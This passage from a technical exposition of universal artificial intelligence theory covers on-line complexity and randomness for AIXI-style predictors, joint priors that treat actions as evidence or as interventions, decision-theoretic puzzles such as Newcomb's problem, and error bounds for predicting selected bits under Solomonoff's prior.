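The agent may therefore use the history in any way, even an uncomputable one, and it may randomize its actions. It may even know μ. Suwandi rules out policies that depend on which environment is the true one, because that analysis draws the environment at random and needs one policy for all environments. The error bound for a given μ holds without this restriction. However, the actions of an agent that knows μ are evidence about μ that ξ does not use.

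The condition fails if an action contains information about a coming percept that the history does not. Suppose the percepts are fair coin tosses, and the agent sees each toss in advance and plays it as its action. Every percept then equals the action before it, so the predictions of ξ approach certainty, while μ still gives each percept probability 1/2. Because μ no longer describes the percepts correctly, d_t approaches 1/2 and its sum over all cycles is infinite. The predictions of ξ are still good, and the bound for deterministic environments applies to them, since a very short program can copy each action as the next percept.

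### The on-line coding theorem

The bounds so far assume that some environment produced the percepts. Chernov and colleagues relate the predictions of ξ to the complexity of the percepts without any such assumption, using two measures of complexity. One is the length of the shortest interactive program, which they call the on-line decision complexity KR. The other, the on-line a priori complexity, is

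KA = −log₂ ξ(e||a).

Because ξ(e||a) is the product of the probabilities p_t that ξ assigns to the individual percepts, KA is the sum of −log₂ p_t over all cycles. This sum is the logarithmic loss, a common measure of prediction error. A percept predicted with probability 1/2 adds one bit, and one predicted with probability 1/8 adds three.

In this notation, the earlier bounds on −log₂ ξ(e||a) are the on-line coding theorem: up to additive constants,

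KR ≤ KA ≤ KR + 2 log KR.

If the shortest interactive program has 1,000 bits, for example, the total loss of ξ is between 1,000 and about 1,020 bits, give or take a constant. The second inequality guarantees that ξ predicts well whenever a short program exists. The first gives the converse, that ξ predicts a long history well only if a short program can reproduce it. If ξ predicts a million binary percepts with a total loss of only 500 bits, then an interactive program of about 500 bits can reproduce them.

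The proof of the second inequality uses a machine that picks a length n with probability proportional to 1/n² and then picks the n bits of an interactive program by tossing coins. It picks any particular n-bit program with probability about 2^(−n)/n². The machine's behaviour is a lower semicomputable chronological semimeasure, so ξ dominates it. The negative logarithm of 2^(−n)/n² is n + 2 log n.

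The first inequality is harder to prove. Without actions, one can give every sufficiently probable string its own short program, but a program that receives actions must also print each percept before it receives the next action. Chernov and colleagues therefore assign the programs cycle by cycle. For each length n, they ensure that if ξ exceeds j · 2^(−n) on a history, at least j programs of length n produce the history's percepts in response to its actions.

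For the first cycle, an algorithm approximates ξ from below and assigns a history another program whenever its value passes the next multiple of 2^(−n). For the second cycle, it chooses only among programs that already produce the right first percept. Suppose that, after some action, it must assign j_0 of these programs to the percept 0 and j_1 to the percept 1. The values of ξ on the two longer histories then add up to more than (j_0 + j_1) · 2^(−n). By the chronological condition, the value on the shorter history is at least as large, so that history already has at least j_0 + j_1 programs. For a different second action, the algorithm divides the same programs separately. It handles later cycles in the same way, so every history whose value exceeds 2^(−n) ends up with at least one program of n bits.

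Up to a constant, KR is at most the complexity of the percepts alone, because an interactive program can ignore its input, and at least the complexity of the percepts given all the actions in advance. Similarly, ξ dominates the environment that ignores the actions and generates percepts with the probabilities of M. Taking the actions into account can therefore reduce the total loss by a large amount and increase it by at most a constant.

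### On-line randomness

The example of the referee whose coin tosses might be dishonest raises the question of when a single infinite history is compatible with a computable chronological measure μ. A test of μ specifies which histories count as suspicious, but an agent may be able to produce one through its choice of actions. The test is therefore fair only if the suspicious histories have small upper probability, meaning they are unlikely whatever the agent does.

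Chernov and colleagues call a set of infinite histories on-line effectively null if an algorithm, given any ε > 0, can list finite histories that meet two conditions. Every member of the set begins with a listed history, and the upper probability of reaching at least one listed history stays below ε however long the list grows. One such set contains all the others. The percepts in a history are on-line random with respect to μ if the history lies outside this largest set. With only one possible action, this is Martin-Löf randomness, the standard definition of randomness for a single sequence.

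The on-line Levin–Schnorr theorem gives a criterion in terms of ξ. The percepts are on-line random if and only if there is a constant c such that, after every number of cycles,

KA ≥ −log₂ μ(e||a) − c.

Equivalently, the ratio ξ(e||a)/μ(e||a) never exceeds some fixed bound. Dominance already keeps the ratio above a positive constant on every history, so the percepts are random exactly when ξ and μ agree up to a constant factor along the entire history.

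The ratio ξ/μ after any history can be interpreted as a gambler's capital. The gambler starts with at most 1 and divides the capital among the possible next percepts in proportion to the predictions of ξ, at odds that are fair according to μ. Suppose μ is a fair coin, but the percepts keep copying the actions. With the mixture of three environments, the gambler has more than 500,000 times the initial capital after 20 cycles, which is strong evidence against the coin.

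Betting also explains one half of the theorem. The μ-weighted average of the gambler's capital over the possible next percepts is at most the current capital, and actions do not change the capital. So under any policy, the probability that the capital ever exceeds 1/ε is at most ε. Since an algorithm can list the histories on which the capital exceeds 1/ε, the infinite histories with unbounded capital form an on-line effectively null set.

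For the other half, suppose an infinite history belongs to such a set. For each n, take the list for ε = 2^(−2n). Chernov and colleagues construct from it a lower semicomputable semimeasure S_n that is more than 2^(2n) times μ on every listed history. The sum of 2^(−n) · S_n over all n is then more than 2^n times μ on every history in the nth list. Every list contains a beginning of the infinite history, and ξ dominates the sum, so the ratio ξ/μ is unbounded along this history.

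Suppose the tosses of a fair coin form a Martin-Löf random sequence. The tosses are not on-line random if each action equals the next toss. They are on-line random if each action repeats the previous toss, even though someone who had all the actions in advance could read every toss from the action after it. For an agent with a computable policy, on-line randomness is the same as ordinary Martin-Löf randomness with the policy built into the measure. The definition is needed for agents such as AIXI, whose policy is not computable.

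On-line random tosses also have the right frequencies. Chernov and colleagues consider computable rules that select tosses using only what is known before each toss, including the latest action. If a rule selects infinitely many tosses, the proportion of heads among them approaches one half. For example, if the agent plays 1 in infinitely many cycles, the proportion of heads in those cycles approaches one half.

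However, randomness does not guarantee that the predictions of ξ converge to those of μ. The ratio ξ/μ may keep rising and falling between its bounds, and whenever it changes noticeably, the predictions for that percept differ. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences* (2007) proves that, for some universal semimeasures over sequences, the predictions fail to converge on some random sequence. A sequence is an interaction with only one possible action, so the same can happen with a universal chronological semimeasure. This is consistent with Hutter's theorem, which guarantees convergence with probability one and so allows exceptions on a set of histories with probability zero.

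### Only the history that occurs

All of these results concern the percepts that follow the agent's actual actions, and *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000) notes that convergence is guaranteed only along the sequence that actually occurs. If the copying environment is the true one and the agent always plays 0, the total error is only 0.28. But the copying and constant environments keep their weights in a ratio of two to one, so the predicted probability that action 1 would produce percept 1 stays near 2/3 forever, although the true probability is 1. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calls an environment uniform if the errors for alternative actions are at most a constant times the error for the action taken. The copying environment is not uniform here, since the error for action 0 tends to zero while the error for action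 1 stays near 1/3.

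## Priors over whole histories, in which actions have probabilities too

The chronological mixture ξ gives actions no probability, so under ξ an action is not itself evidence about the environment, even if the same cause shaped both the action and the percepts that follow it. A joint prior can use such connections. Each of its hypotheses is a semimeasure over whole histories and describes a world that contains the agent.

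### The agent as part of the world

Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who has no reason to think that the game is also simulating the player. But the laws of physics that govern a robot's surroundings also govern its processor, so one short program might explain both its percepts and its actions. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) add in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* that an agent that has to inspect and repair itself, such as a distant space probe, needs an accurate model of its own workings.

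An agent's actions may also give information about other agents. Two agents can behave alike because they have a common origin, as copies of one AI model do, or because they found similar solutions to similar problems. The clearest example in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* is the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an agent and its exact copy each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. Both receive 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 3 and the other receives nothing. The agent's choice is excellent evidence of what the copy will choose, although it does not cause the copy's choice. A prior that favours short programs also favours worlds with similar agents, because one piece of code can describe them all.

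A third argument comes from imitation. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) points out that children learn how to apologize or take turns largely by watching others, without any explicit reward. To act on such a pattern, the learner has to continue it with its own actions. A chronological semimeasure can predict a demonstrator's next action, since the demonstrator's behaviour is part of the learner's percepts, but it assigns no probabilities to the learner's own next action. A joint hypothesis assigns probabilities to both.

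### From a joint prior to an environment

To choose an action, a planner has to know how the percepts depend on it. Wyeth and Hutter therefore define a map, env, that turns a joint semimeasure ν into an environment:

env(ν)(e_1…e_t || a_1…a_t) = ν(e_1|a_1) · ν(e_2|a_1 e_1 a_2) · … · ν(e_t|a_1 e_1 … a_t).

The map keeps the factors for percepts and drops those for actions. The result satisfies the chronological condition, because after any action the probabilities of the next percept add up to at most 1. Applying the map to the universal prior M gives M_env.

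Each factor is a ratio, ν(hae)/ν(ha), which is undefined if the history ha has probability zero under ν. This cannot happen with M, because M includes a world that produces every symbol by tossing a fair coin, and every finite history has positive probability in that world.

Since ratios of lower semicomputable numbers need not be lower semicomputable, env(ν) may also fall outside the class of environments that ξ covers. Wyeth and Hutter suspect that this does happen, though they have found no clean example of it for the percept positions of a history. (The problem disappears for machines with a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about the outputs of such machines, because they can compute the conditional probabilities directly.)

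### Actions as evidence

Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI uses M in the most direct way, by conditioning on the whole history, including the agent's actions. It predicts percepts with M_env and takes the actions that maximize expected reward under those predictions. The probabilities that M gives to actions affect what joint AIXI learns, but it doesn't use them to choose actions.

Let ν_1, ν_2 and so on be the lower semicomputable joint semimeasures, with weights w_i in M, and let h be the history before cycle t. By the definition of conditional probability,

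M(e_t|h a_t) = M(h a_t e_t) / M(h a_t) = Σ w_i · ν_i(h a_t e_t) / M(h a_t).

Since ν_i(h a_t e_t) equals ν_i(h a_t) · ν_i(e_t|h a_t), this is a weighted average of the predictions of the individual worlds:

M(e_t|h a_t) = Σ w_i(h a_t) · ν_i(e_t|h a_t), with w_i(h a_t) = w_i · ν_i(h a_t) / M(h a_t).

The posterior weights w_i(h a_t) add up to 1. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* splits their update in each cycle into two steps. The action multiplies the weight of ν_i by ν_i(a_t|h)/M(a_t|h), and the percept then multiplies it by ν_i(e_t|h a_t)/M(e_t|h a_t). A world therefore gains weight in the first step whenever it assigned the agent's action a higher probability than the mixture did.

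This has a consequence for the form of M_env. The chronological mixture is linear: it adds up environments with weights that are the same for every history. For M_env, write h_k for the history before cycle k. The probability of a whole history under M is M_env(e||a) times the product of the action probabilities M(a_k|h_k), and every ν_i factors in the same way. (For the first action, M(a_1|h_1) just means M(a_1).) Substituting these products into M = Σ w_i ν_i and dividing by the action probabilities gives

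M_env(e||a) = Σ w_i · R_i · env(ν_i)(e||a),

where R_i is the product of the ratios ν_i(a_k|h_k)/M(a_k|h_k) over all cycles so far. R_i measures how much better ν_i predicted the actions than M did. It varies from history to history, so M_env is not the linear mixture of the environments env(ν_i) with weights w_i.

One can still write M_env as a trivial linear mixture, with all the weight on the single environment M_env. An agent with this one hypothesis would behave exactly like joint AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* objects that such an agent would be certain about its environment, whereas joint AIXI is uncertain about which world it inhabits.

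The simple proof of dominance also fails, because the factor R_i can become arbitrarily small if the world assigns the agent's actions much less probability than M does.

### The link to evidential decision theory

Philosophers disagree about whether a decision maker should treat an action as evidence about things it does not cause. Everitt and colleagues describe the dispute with a hidden state s that may influence both the action a and the percept e. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action with

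P(e|a) = Σ P(s|a) · P(e|s,a),

whereas causal decision theory uses

P(e|do(a)) = Σ P(s) · P(e|s,a).

Both sums run over the hidden states s. The notation do(a) means that something outside the model sets the action, so s does not influence a. The formulas differ only in whether the action changes the probabilities of the hidden states.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a transparent box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, since doing so is evidence that the million is there. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice can no longer affect the contents.

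Causal decision theory does better than evidential decision theory in the toxoplasmosis problem. A parasite causes discomfort and makes its hosts fond of cats, and the agent must decide whether to pet a kitten. Petting is pleasant and does not cause the infection, so causal decision theory recommends it. Evidential decision theory advises against it, because petting is evidence of having the parasite. Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by how much utility its followers obtain. By this standard, the causal agent loses in Newcomb's problem and the evidential agent loses in the toxoplasmosis problem, so they accept neither theory as final.

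For a joint prior, the formula for M(e_t|h a_t) is the evidential formula with possible worlds ν_i in place of hidden states s, which is why Wyeth and Hutter describe M_env as a form of sequential action-evidential decision theory.

A policy-evidential theory differs from an action-evidential one in that it also conditions on what the agent would do later. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. A policy-evidential agent reasons that it would not pet the kitten, takes this as evidence that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. An action-evidential agent has not yet met a kitten, so it lacks this evidence and goes to the doctor. Joint AIXI is action-evidential, and Wyeth and Hutter concede that it is arguably short-sighted in ignoring its own intended actions.

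The choice of rule can reverse a decision. Suppose a joint prior for the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma contains two worlds, each with weight 1/2. In one, both players almost always cooperate, and in the other, both almost always defect. If the action counts as evidence, cooperating makes the cooperative world nearly certain and gives an expected reward of about 2, while defecting gives about 1. If the action leaves the weights at 1/2, the copy cooperates with probability 1/2 whatever the agent does, so the expected reward is 1 for cooperating and 2 for defecting.

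*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adopts the evidential rule partly because the rule makes such cooperation possible, and partly because current sequence models estimate ordinary conditional probabilities and offer no easy way to compute the effect of an intervention.

### Actions as interventions

Ortega also starts from hypotheses that give probabilities to actions, but does not let the agent learn from its own actions, because that would create a feedback loop. Suppose two hypotheses, each with weight one half, agree about every percept, but one gives action 1 probability 0.9 in every cycle and the other gives it probability 0.1. The agent draws its actions at random from the mixture. If its first action happens to be 1 and it treats this as evidence, the weight of the first hypothesis rises to 0.9, and the probability of playing 1 again rises from 0.5 to 0.82. The agent can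 thus come to favor an action only because it happened to choose it first, although it has learned nothing about how its environment responds.

Ortega's rule removes the action probabilities from the update. After a history h with actions a and percepts e, the weight of ν_i is

w_i(h) = w_i · env(ν_i)(e||a) / Σ w_j · env(ν_j)(e||a),

where the sum runs over all worlds ν_j. A new percept changes the weights by Bayes' rule, and a new action leaves them as they were. The predicted probability of a percept is the average of ν_i(e_t|h a_t) with these weights.

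The agent uses the same weights to act. It takes action a with probability Σ w_i(h) · ν_i(a|h), which is the same as picking a world at random according to the current weights and then drawing the action from that world. The action probabilities in a world thus affect what the agent does but not what it believes. The agent does not maximize reward, although its percepts may include rewards.

Multiplying the percept predictions over all cycles gives Σ w_i · env(ν_i)(e||a). Unlike M_env, this is a linear mixture with fixed weights. For every sequence of actions it is at least w_i times env(ν_i), so it dominates the environment part of each world, by the same argument as for ξ.

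Ortega's rule never counts the agent's own actions as evidence about the hidden state, which makes it stricter than the causal decision theory of Everitt and colleagues. Their causal agent excludes only the action it is now considering. Once it has taken the action, the action becomes part of the history and counts as evidence.

### One history under both rules

The earlier example with three environments becomes a joint prior if each environment also assigns probabilities to actions. The copying world has weight 1/2 and assigns action 1 probability 1/10 in every cycle. The coin world has weight 1/4 and assigns action 1 probability 9/10. The constant world, which always returns the percept 0, has weight 1/4 and assigns each action probability 1/2.

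Suppose the agent plays 1 and receives percept 1. If the action counts as evidence, the mixture gives it probability 1/20 + 9/40 + 1/8 = 2/5, and the weight of the copying world falls to (1/20)/(2/5) = 1/8. The coin world's weight rises to 9/16 and the constant world's to 5/16. The predicted probability of percept 1 is 1/8 + 9/32 = 13/32. When the percept arrives, the constant world's weight falls to 0 and the copying world's becomes (1/8)/(13/32) = 4/13.

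If the action is an intervention, it leaves the weights unchanged. As in the earlier example, percept 1 then has probability 5/8, and observing it raises the weight of the copying world to 4/5. The same history therefore makes the copying world four times as likely as the coin world if the action is an intervention, but less likely than the coin world if the action counts as evidence.

The following table continues the example with the action 0 and the percept 0.

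| Latest symbol | Copying world, actions as evidence | Copying world, actions as interventions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Action 1 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Percept 1 | 4/13 | 4/5 |
| Action 0 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| Percept 0 | 8/9 | 8/9 |

The weights agree again after the action 0 because the evidence from the two actions cancels out. The copying and coin worlds both give the actions 1 and 0 the joint probability 9/100. But M_env still gives the percepts 1 and 0 the probability 13/32 · 9/10, or about 0.37, whereas the linear mixture gives them 9/16, or about 0.56.

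The causal rule of Everitt and colleagues gives a different prediction for the second percept. Under this rule, the first action now counts as evidence but the second does not, so the copying world still has weight 4/13. Percept 0 therefore has probability 4/13 + 9/26 = 17/26, or about 0.65, while both of the other rules give 9/10.

The difference grows if the agent plays 1 in every cycle and the percepts keep copying it. When actions are evidence, the odds of the copying world against the coin world start at two to one and shrink by a factor of 2/9 in each cycle. The predicted probability of percept 1 falls towards 1/2, although every percept has matched the action. When actions are interventions, the odds double in each cycle. Unlike this small mixture, the full prior M also contains a world that copies actions and makes action 1 nearly certain. M contains such a world for every computable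 way of acting, but it may contain none that fits the actions of an uncomputable agent or an adversary.

The intervention rule's predictions depend on how one divides the prior into worlds. Suppose one merges the copying and coin worlds into a single world of weight 3/4 that behaves like one of the two, chosen secretly at random at the start with odds of two to one. Every history keeps its probability, so M_env does not change. But inside the merged world, the agent's action is evidence about which of the two was chosen. Under the intervention rule, the probability of percept 1 after action 1 falls from 5/8 to 39/88, or about 0.44. Everitt and colleagues found the same dependence in their causal agent, whose decisions can change when one moves uncertainty from the hidden state to the randomness of the environment. They know of no general principle for deciding where to put it. A universal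 class contains the separate worlds as well as the merged one, so the mixture still dominates their environment parts.

### A bound on the agent's own actions

The error bounds for ξ concern percepts. Ortega proves one for actions, in a setting where someone else sometimes shows the agent what to do. The setting can be pictured as a stream of questions and answers. The world supplies every question, and a random device called the gate determines whether the world or the agent supplies each answer. The agent sees the world's answers as part of its percepts and learns from them. When the agent has to answer, the target is the answer the world would have supplied.

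Let μ be the true world, with weight w_μ in the mixture, and let D_t be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target distribution and the distribution from which the agent draws its tth answer. Let ρ be the probability that the gate leaves an answer to the agent. It may vary with the history, but ρ/(1 − ρ) must never exceed some constant r. Then

E[D_1 + D_2 + …] ≤ r · ln(1/w_μ).

The world's answers are evidence, so the usual cancellation and dominance bound their total expected divergence by ln(1/w_μ). This also gives a bound for the agent's answers. Just before the gate decides who answers, the history already fixes the divergence Δ at the coming answer. The agent has to answer with probability ρ and the world answers with probability 1 − ρ, so the step adds ρΔ to the agent's expected total and (1 − ρ)Δ to the world's. The agent's total is therefore at most r times the world's.

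For a world with weight 2^(−100) and a gate that tosses a fair coin, the bound is about 69. If the gate leaves nine answers in ten to the agent, the bound rises to about 624. When every question has a single correct answer, the expected number of wrong answers is at most this bound. When the targets are random, the expected number of times that the agent's distribution is off by more than ε on the probability of some event is at most the bound divided by 2ε².

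The target can be any computable rule for answering questions, including one that computes the reward-maximizing action in a described situation. For each such rule, Ortega constructs a stream in which every question recurs infinitely often and, if there are infinitely many questions, new ones keep appearing. The expected number of mistakes is finite, so the agent eventually answers even new questions correctly, which it could not do by memorizing old answers.

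The assumptions about the gate are strong. Its choice of who answers may depend on the visible history but must be independent of the answer that the world would give. If a teacher answers the easy questions and leaves the hard ones to the agent, the teacher's answers are not representative. The history must also not reveal in advance who will answer. Otherwise two worlds could agree on every answer that the teacher gives and disagree whenever the agent has to act, and the agent could not tell them apart, because its own past answers are not evidence. The agent must also answer infinitely often, and μ must be a measure in Ortega's class. Ortega also stresses that the theorem guarantees neither high reward nor safety. It concerns how closely the agent follows the target, which may be harmful.

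### The cost of Ortega's class

The intervention rule works on the individual factors of a joint semimeasure, so Ortega defines each world by its one-step probabilities ν(x|h) for every history h and next symbol x. Each of these must be lower semicomputable, meaning that an algorithm can approximate it from below. Solomonoff's M sums over a larger class, in which only the probability of the whole string must be lower semicomputable.

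Starting from the factors defines the world's response even to actions that the world gives probability zero, where a ratio of string probabilities would be 0/0.

The drawback is that the class excludes some lower semicomputable semimeasures, including M itself. It still contains all computable measures, because the ratio of two computable numbers is computable once the denominator is known to be positive. The error bounds require the world to be a computable measure, so the class still covers the worlds to which they apply.

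For percepts, the restriction makes Ortega's mixture no stronger than ξ. The environment part of each of its worlds is a product of lower semicomputable factors, so the mixture is a lower semicomputable chronological semimeasure, and ξ dominates it. The mixture dominates every environment whose one-step probabilities are lower semicomputable, because choosing actions by fair coin tosses turns any such environment into a world in Ortega's class. This argument does not cover the environments in Hutter's class whose one-step probabilities are not lower semicomputable.

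### A mixture of environment parts

Wyeth and Hutter consider the same kind of mixture without Ortega's restriction. They apply the map env to every lower semicomputable joint semimeasure separately and add up the results:

ξ_env(e||a) = Σ w_i · env(ν_i)(e||a).

(If some ν_i gives an action probability zero, one can set the undefined factors that follow to zero.) ξ_env differs from M_env in the order of the two operations. M_env mixes the worlds and then extracts an environment, which lets actions change the weights. ξ_env extracts the environments before mixing them, so only percepts can change its weights.

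ξ_env dominates ξ because ξ combined with fair coin tosses for the actions is one of the ν_i, and its environment part is ξ again. The sum therefore contains ξ with some positive weight w, and ξ_env is at least w times ξ for all percepts and actions.

It dominates M_env because M is lower semicomputable and is therefore one of the ν_i, so env(M) is a term of the sum.

ξ_env satisfies the chronological condition and dominates ξ, so the bounds on percept errors under arbitrary actions hold for it too, with a different constant. It also predicts almost as well as M_env wherever treating actions as evidence improves prediction. Wyeth and Hutter interpret ξ_env as giving some weight to both evidential and causal decision theory, with both evaluated by causal standards because only percepts affect the weights.

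In the three-world example, a mixture can start with weight one half on the M_env of the three worlds and one half on their linear mixture. Both weights are still one half after action 1. Percept 1 then arrives. The linear mixture had given it probability 5/8 and M_env had given it 13/32, so the weight of the linear mixture rises to 20/33 and that of M_env falls to 13/33. If the actions had been evidence for the right world, M_env would have gained weight instead.

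The drawback of ξ_env is that its terms contain ratios, so it may not be lower semicomputable (an algorithm may be unable to approximate it from below). If it were, it would belong to Hutter's class, over which ξ is universal, so ξ would dominate ξ_env and therefore M_env too. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that ξ does not dominate M_env. If they are right, ξ_env is outside Hutter's class.

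## Whether a prior over whole histories can predict percepts under arbitrary actions

In the copying environment, every percept repeats the action before it, so a history is a string of doubled bits such as 0011110011. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, remarked that a child would quickly learn that each even-numbered bit equals the bit before it, even if the odd-numbered bits follow no pattern. He listed as an open problem whether Solomonoff's prior M learns this too. In the general problem, called the prediction of selected bits, some algorithm correctly predicts certain bits of a sequence and the other bits are arbitrary. The question is whether M's predictions become correct on the bits that the algorithm predicts.

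ξ predicts percepts under arbitrary actions with a total error below a constant. The same argument fails for M because M also assigns probabilities to the actions. M includes a world in which each action is a fair coin toss and each percept copies the action. By dominance, M therefore gives any history of t copying cycles a probability of at least c · 2^(−t), for some constant c > 0. This probability is the product of M_env(e||a), which collects M's conditional probabilities for the percepts, and M's conditional probabilities for the actions. If M gave every action probability 1/2, then M_env is at least c. But if M predicted the actions slightly better, with a total probability of 2^(−0.9t), dominance guarantees only that M_env is at least c · 2^(−0.1t), which tends to 0. M is guaranteed to contain a copying world that closes this gap only if the actions follow a computable policy.

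### Normalized predictions converge

The answer for M turns out to depend on normalization. Write the normalized predictions as

M_norm(b|x) = M(xb) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) considered an algorithm f that reads a string and either predicts the next bit or abstains. They proved that if f always halts, predicts infinitely many bits of a sequence ω, and is right every time it predicts, then M_norm(ω_n|ω_1…ω_(n−1)) converges to 1 on the bits that f predicts. They assumed nothing about the other bits.

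The proof compares M with a prior over finished outputs, m(x) = 2^(−K(x)), which is roughly the probability that a random program prints x and halts. Up to a constant factor, m is at least as large as any lower semicomputable function on strings that sums to at most 1.

Call a string a first mistake if f predicts its last bit wrongly and makes no earlier error. No first mistake is the beginning of another, so the values of M on all first mistakes add up to at most 1. On these strings, M is therefore at most a constant times m. At a position where f predicts ω_n, the string with the wrong bit in place of ω_n is a first mistake. Changing the last bit of a string changes K by at most a constant, so

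M_norm(wrong bit) ≤ C · m(ω_1…ω_n) / M(ω_1…ω_n)

for some constant C. The ratio m/M tends to 0 along every infinite sequence. Lattimore and colleagues took this last fact from an unpublished note by Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov report that they could not find a public version. Their own work fills the gap, since they prove that the sum of (m/M)^γ along any sequence is finite for every γ > 1, which forces the ratio to 0.

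The algorithm f must halt on every beginning of ω, but it need not halt on other strings. It is an open question whether the theorem of Lattimore and colleagues still holds if f can abstain by running forever, and they suspect that it doesn't. For example, suppose the bits of ω record which programs halt. An algorithm can predict the ones by running the programs, but when a bit is 0, it runs forever without finding out.

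### Unnormalized predictions can fail

Without normalization, M can fail to predict bits that merely repeat the previous bit. Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence ω in which every even-indexed bit equals the one before it, but M(ω_2n|ω_1…ω_(2n−1)) is below 1 by at least a fixed amount for infinitely many n.

The construction starts with strings that have almost no probability of continuing under M. For a given number n, a procedure begins with the empty string z and approximates M from below until M(z0) or M(z1) exceeds 2^(−n). It then extends z by the other bit and repeats. Each extension excludes a branch with probability above 2^(−n), so there are fewer than 2^n extensions. At the end, M(z0) and M(z1) are both at most 2^(−n). A program that contains only n and this procedure prints z, so M(z) is at least a constant times 2^(−K(n)), which is at least about 1/n². Up to a constant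 factor, the probability that any bit follows z is therefore at most about 2n²/2^n, which is about 0.0008 for n = 20 and 3 in a billion for n = 40.

Joining such strings for larger and larger n gives an infinite sequence along which M infinitely often predicts that the sequence will end. Each n must be large enough to outweigh the effect of the earlier strings. The last step doubles every bit. A program that prints part of the original sequence and then stops becomes a program that prints the doubled version and stops between the two copies of a bit. The conversion reduces a program's weight by at most a constant factor, so a fixed share of the probability is missing at infinitely many even positions.

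This failure is mild. The probability that M assigns to the correct even bit also stays above a positive constant, and since the normalized predictions converge, M eventually assigns the correct bit far more probability than the wrong one. Always guessing the likelier bit therefore leads to only finitely many errors on the even bits.

The failure may also depend on the choice of M. Lattimore and colleagues define M by a universal machine, whereas Bauwens and Kuznetsov allow any lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates all the others. They think the failure occurs for some of these priors but not all, though they give no proof. Two universal priors agree only up to a constant factor, so one could lose probability where the other does not.

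### From bits to environments

Wyeth and Hutter apply both results to an agent by reading the odd bits as actions and the even bits as percepts. Along the bad sequence, infinitely many factors of M_env(e||a) lie below 1 by a fixed amount, so the product tends to 0. The copying environment gives the same percepts probability 1, so ξ gives them at least a fixed positive probability. Therefore, M_env does not dominate ξ.

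The positive result also carries over. If a lower semicomputable environment is deterministic and keeps responding, the next percept is computable from the history, because we can approximate the probabilities of all the percepts until one exceeds 1/2. If percepts from a larger alphabet are written in binary, every bit is a selected bit. The probability that the normalized version of M_env assigns to the next percept therefore converges to 1 in every such environment, whatever the agent does.

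Wyeth and Hutter base their converse conjecture, that ξ does not dominate M_env, on the fact that M_env learns from actions, which should sometimes help it to predict percepts. A theorem in Bauwens's *Asymmetry of the Kolmogorov complexity of online predicting odd and even bits* (2013) partly supports the conjecture. It concerns the product of two universal mixtures, one that predicts only the even bits and one that predicts only the odd bits. Along some sequence, a lower semicomputable semimeasure exceeds this product by a factor of at least (4/3)^n after n pairs of bits. M dominates that semimeasure, so M also outgrows the product. Since M is the product of M_env and M's action probabilities, the theorem implies that either M_env outgrows ξ, as the conjecture requires, or M's action probabilities outgrow the corresponding universal mixture for policies, but it does not determine which.

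### The size of the errors

Convergence alone allows the errors to shrink arbitrarily slowly. Lattimore and colleagues asked whether the total error of M_norm on the selected bits is at most a constant times K(f), which would resemble the bound for ξ. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that no such bound holds.

Let e_n be the probability that M_norm gives to the wrong bit at position n. Bauwens and Kuznetsov consider patterns for which a program of k bits can decide whether any given string fits. For every γ > 1 and every sequence that fits the pattern, they prove that

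Σ e_n^γ ≤ C · k^(2γ) · 2^(γk),

where the sum runs over the positions at which the pattern allows only one bit. The constant C depends on γ but not on the pattern or the sequence. With γ = 2, the sum of the squared errors is finite, so only finitely many errors exceed any given size.

With γ = 1 the sum can be infinite. For doubled bits, there is a sequence whose total error over the first N bits is at least a constant times log N / log log N, for infinitely many N. That expression grows very slowly, from about 4.6 at a million bits to 7.5 at a trillion (with logarithms to base 2). For any pattern, the total error is at most (log N)² · (log log N)² times a constant that depends on the pattern.

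For classification, the exponential factor in k improves to a polynomial. If a k-bit program computes each label within some fixed computable time limit, then the sum of e_n^γ over the labels is at most a constant times k^(1+γ) · (log k)^(2γ), although the sum of e_n itself can still diverge.

| Predictor | Sum of errors | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| ξ, for a deterministic environment of k bits | At most k ln 2 plus a constant | At most k ln 2 plus a constant |
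| M_norm, for a general pattern of k bits | Can be infinite | At most a constant times k⁴ · 2^(2k) |
| M_norm, for a time-limited classifier of k bits | Can be infinite | At most a constant times k³ · (log k)⁴ |

Increasing k from 10 to 20 doubles the term k ln 2 in the bound for ξ, multiplies the bound for classifiers by about 23, and multiplies the bound for general patterns by about 17 million. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether a polynomial bound holds for general patterns.

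### A game of weights and flow

The proofs are based on a game that Andreev and Kumok (2014) devised in *The sum 2^(KM(x)−K(x)) over all prefixes…* to study the ratio m/M. This ratio tends to 0 along every sequence, but they proved that its sum along some sequence is infinite.

Two players, Alice and Bob, take turns on the tree of all binary strings. Alice puts weights w(x) on strings, with a total of at most 1. Bob directs a flow B through the tree, with at most one unit entering at the empty string. At each string x the flow divides between x0 and x1, so B(x0) + B(x1) ≤ B(x). Both players may increase their numbers but never reduce them. Alice wins if, after one of Bob's moves, the ratios w(x)/B(x) along some path add up to more than a given number s. Otherwise Bob wins. In the version with a power γ, the terms of the sum are (w(x)/B(x))^γ instead.

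The weights correspond to the numerators of the errors, and the flow, which is a semimeasure, corresponds to the denominators. At each string x where the pattern fixes the next bit, w(x) stands for the value of M on x followed by the wrong bit. Each of these extended strings ends at its first mistake, so the weights add up to at most 1.

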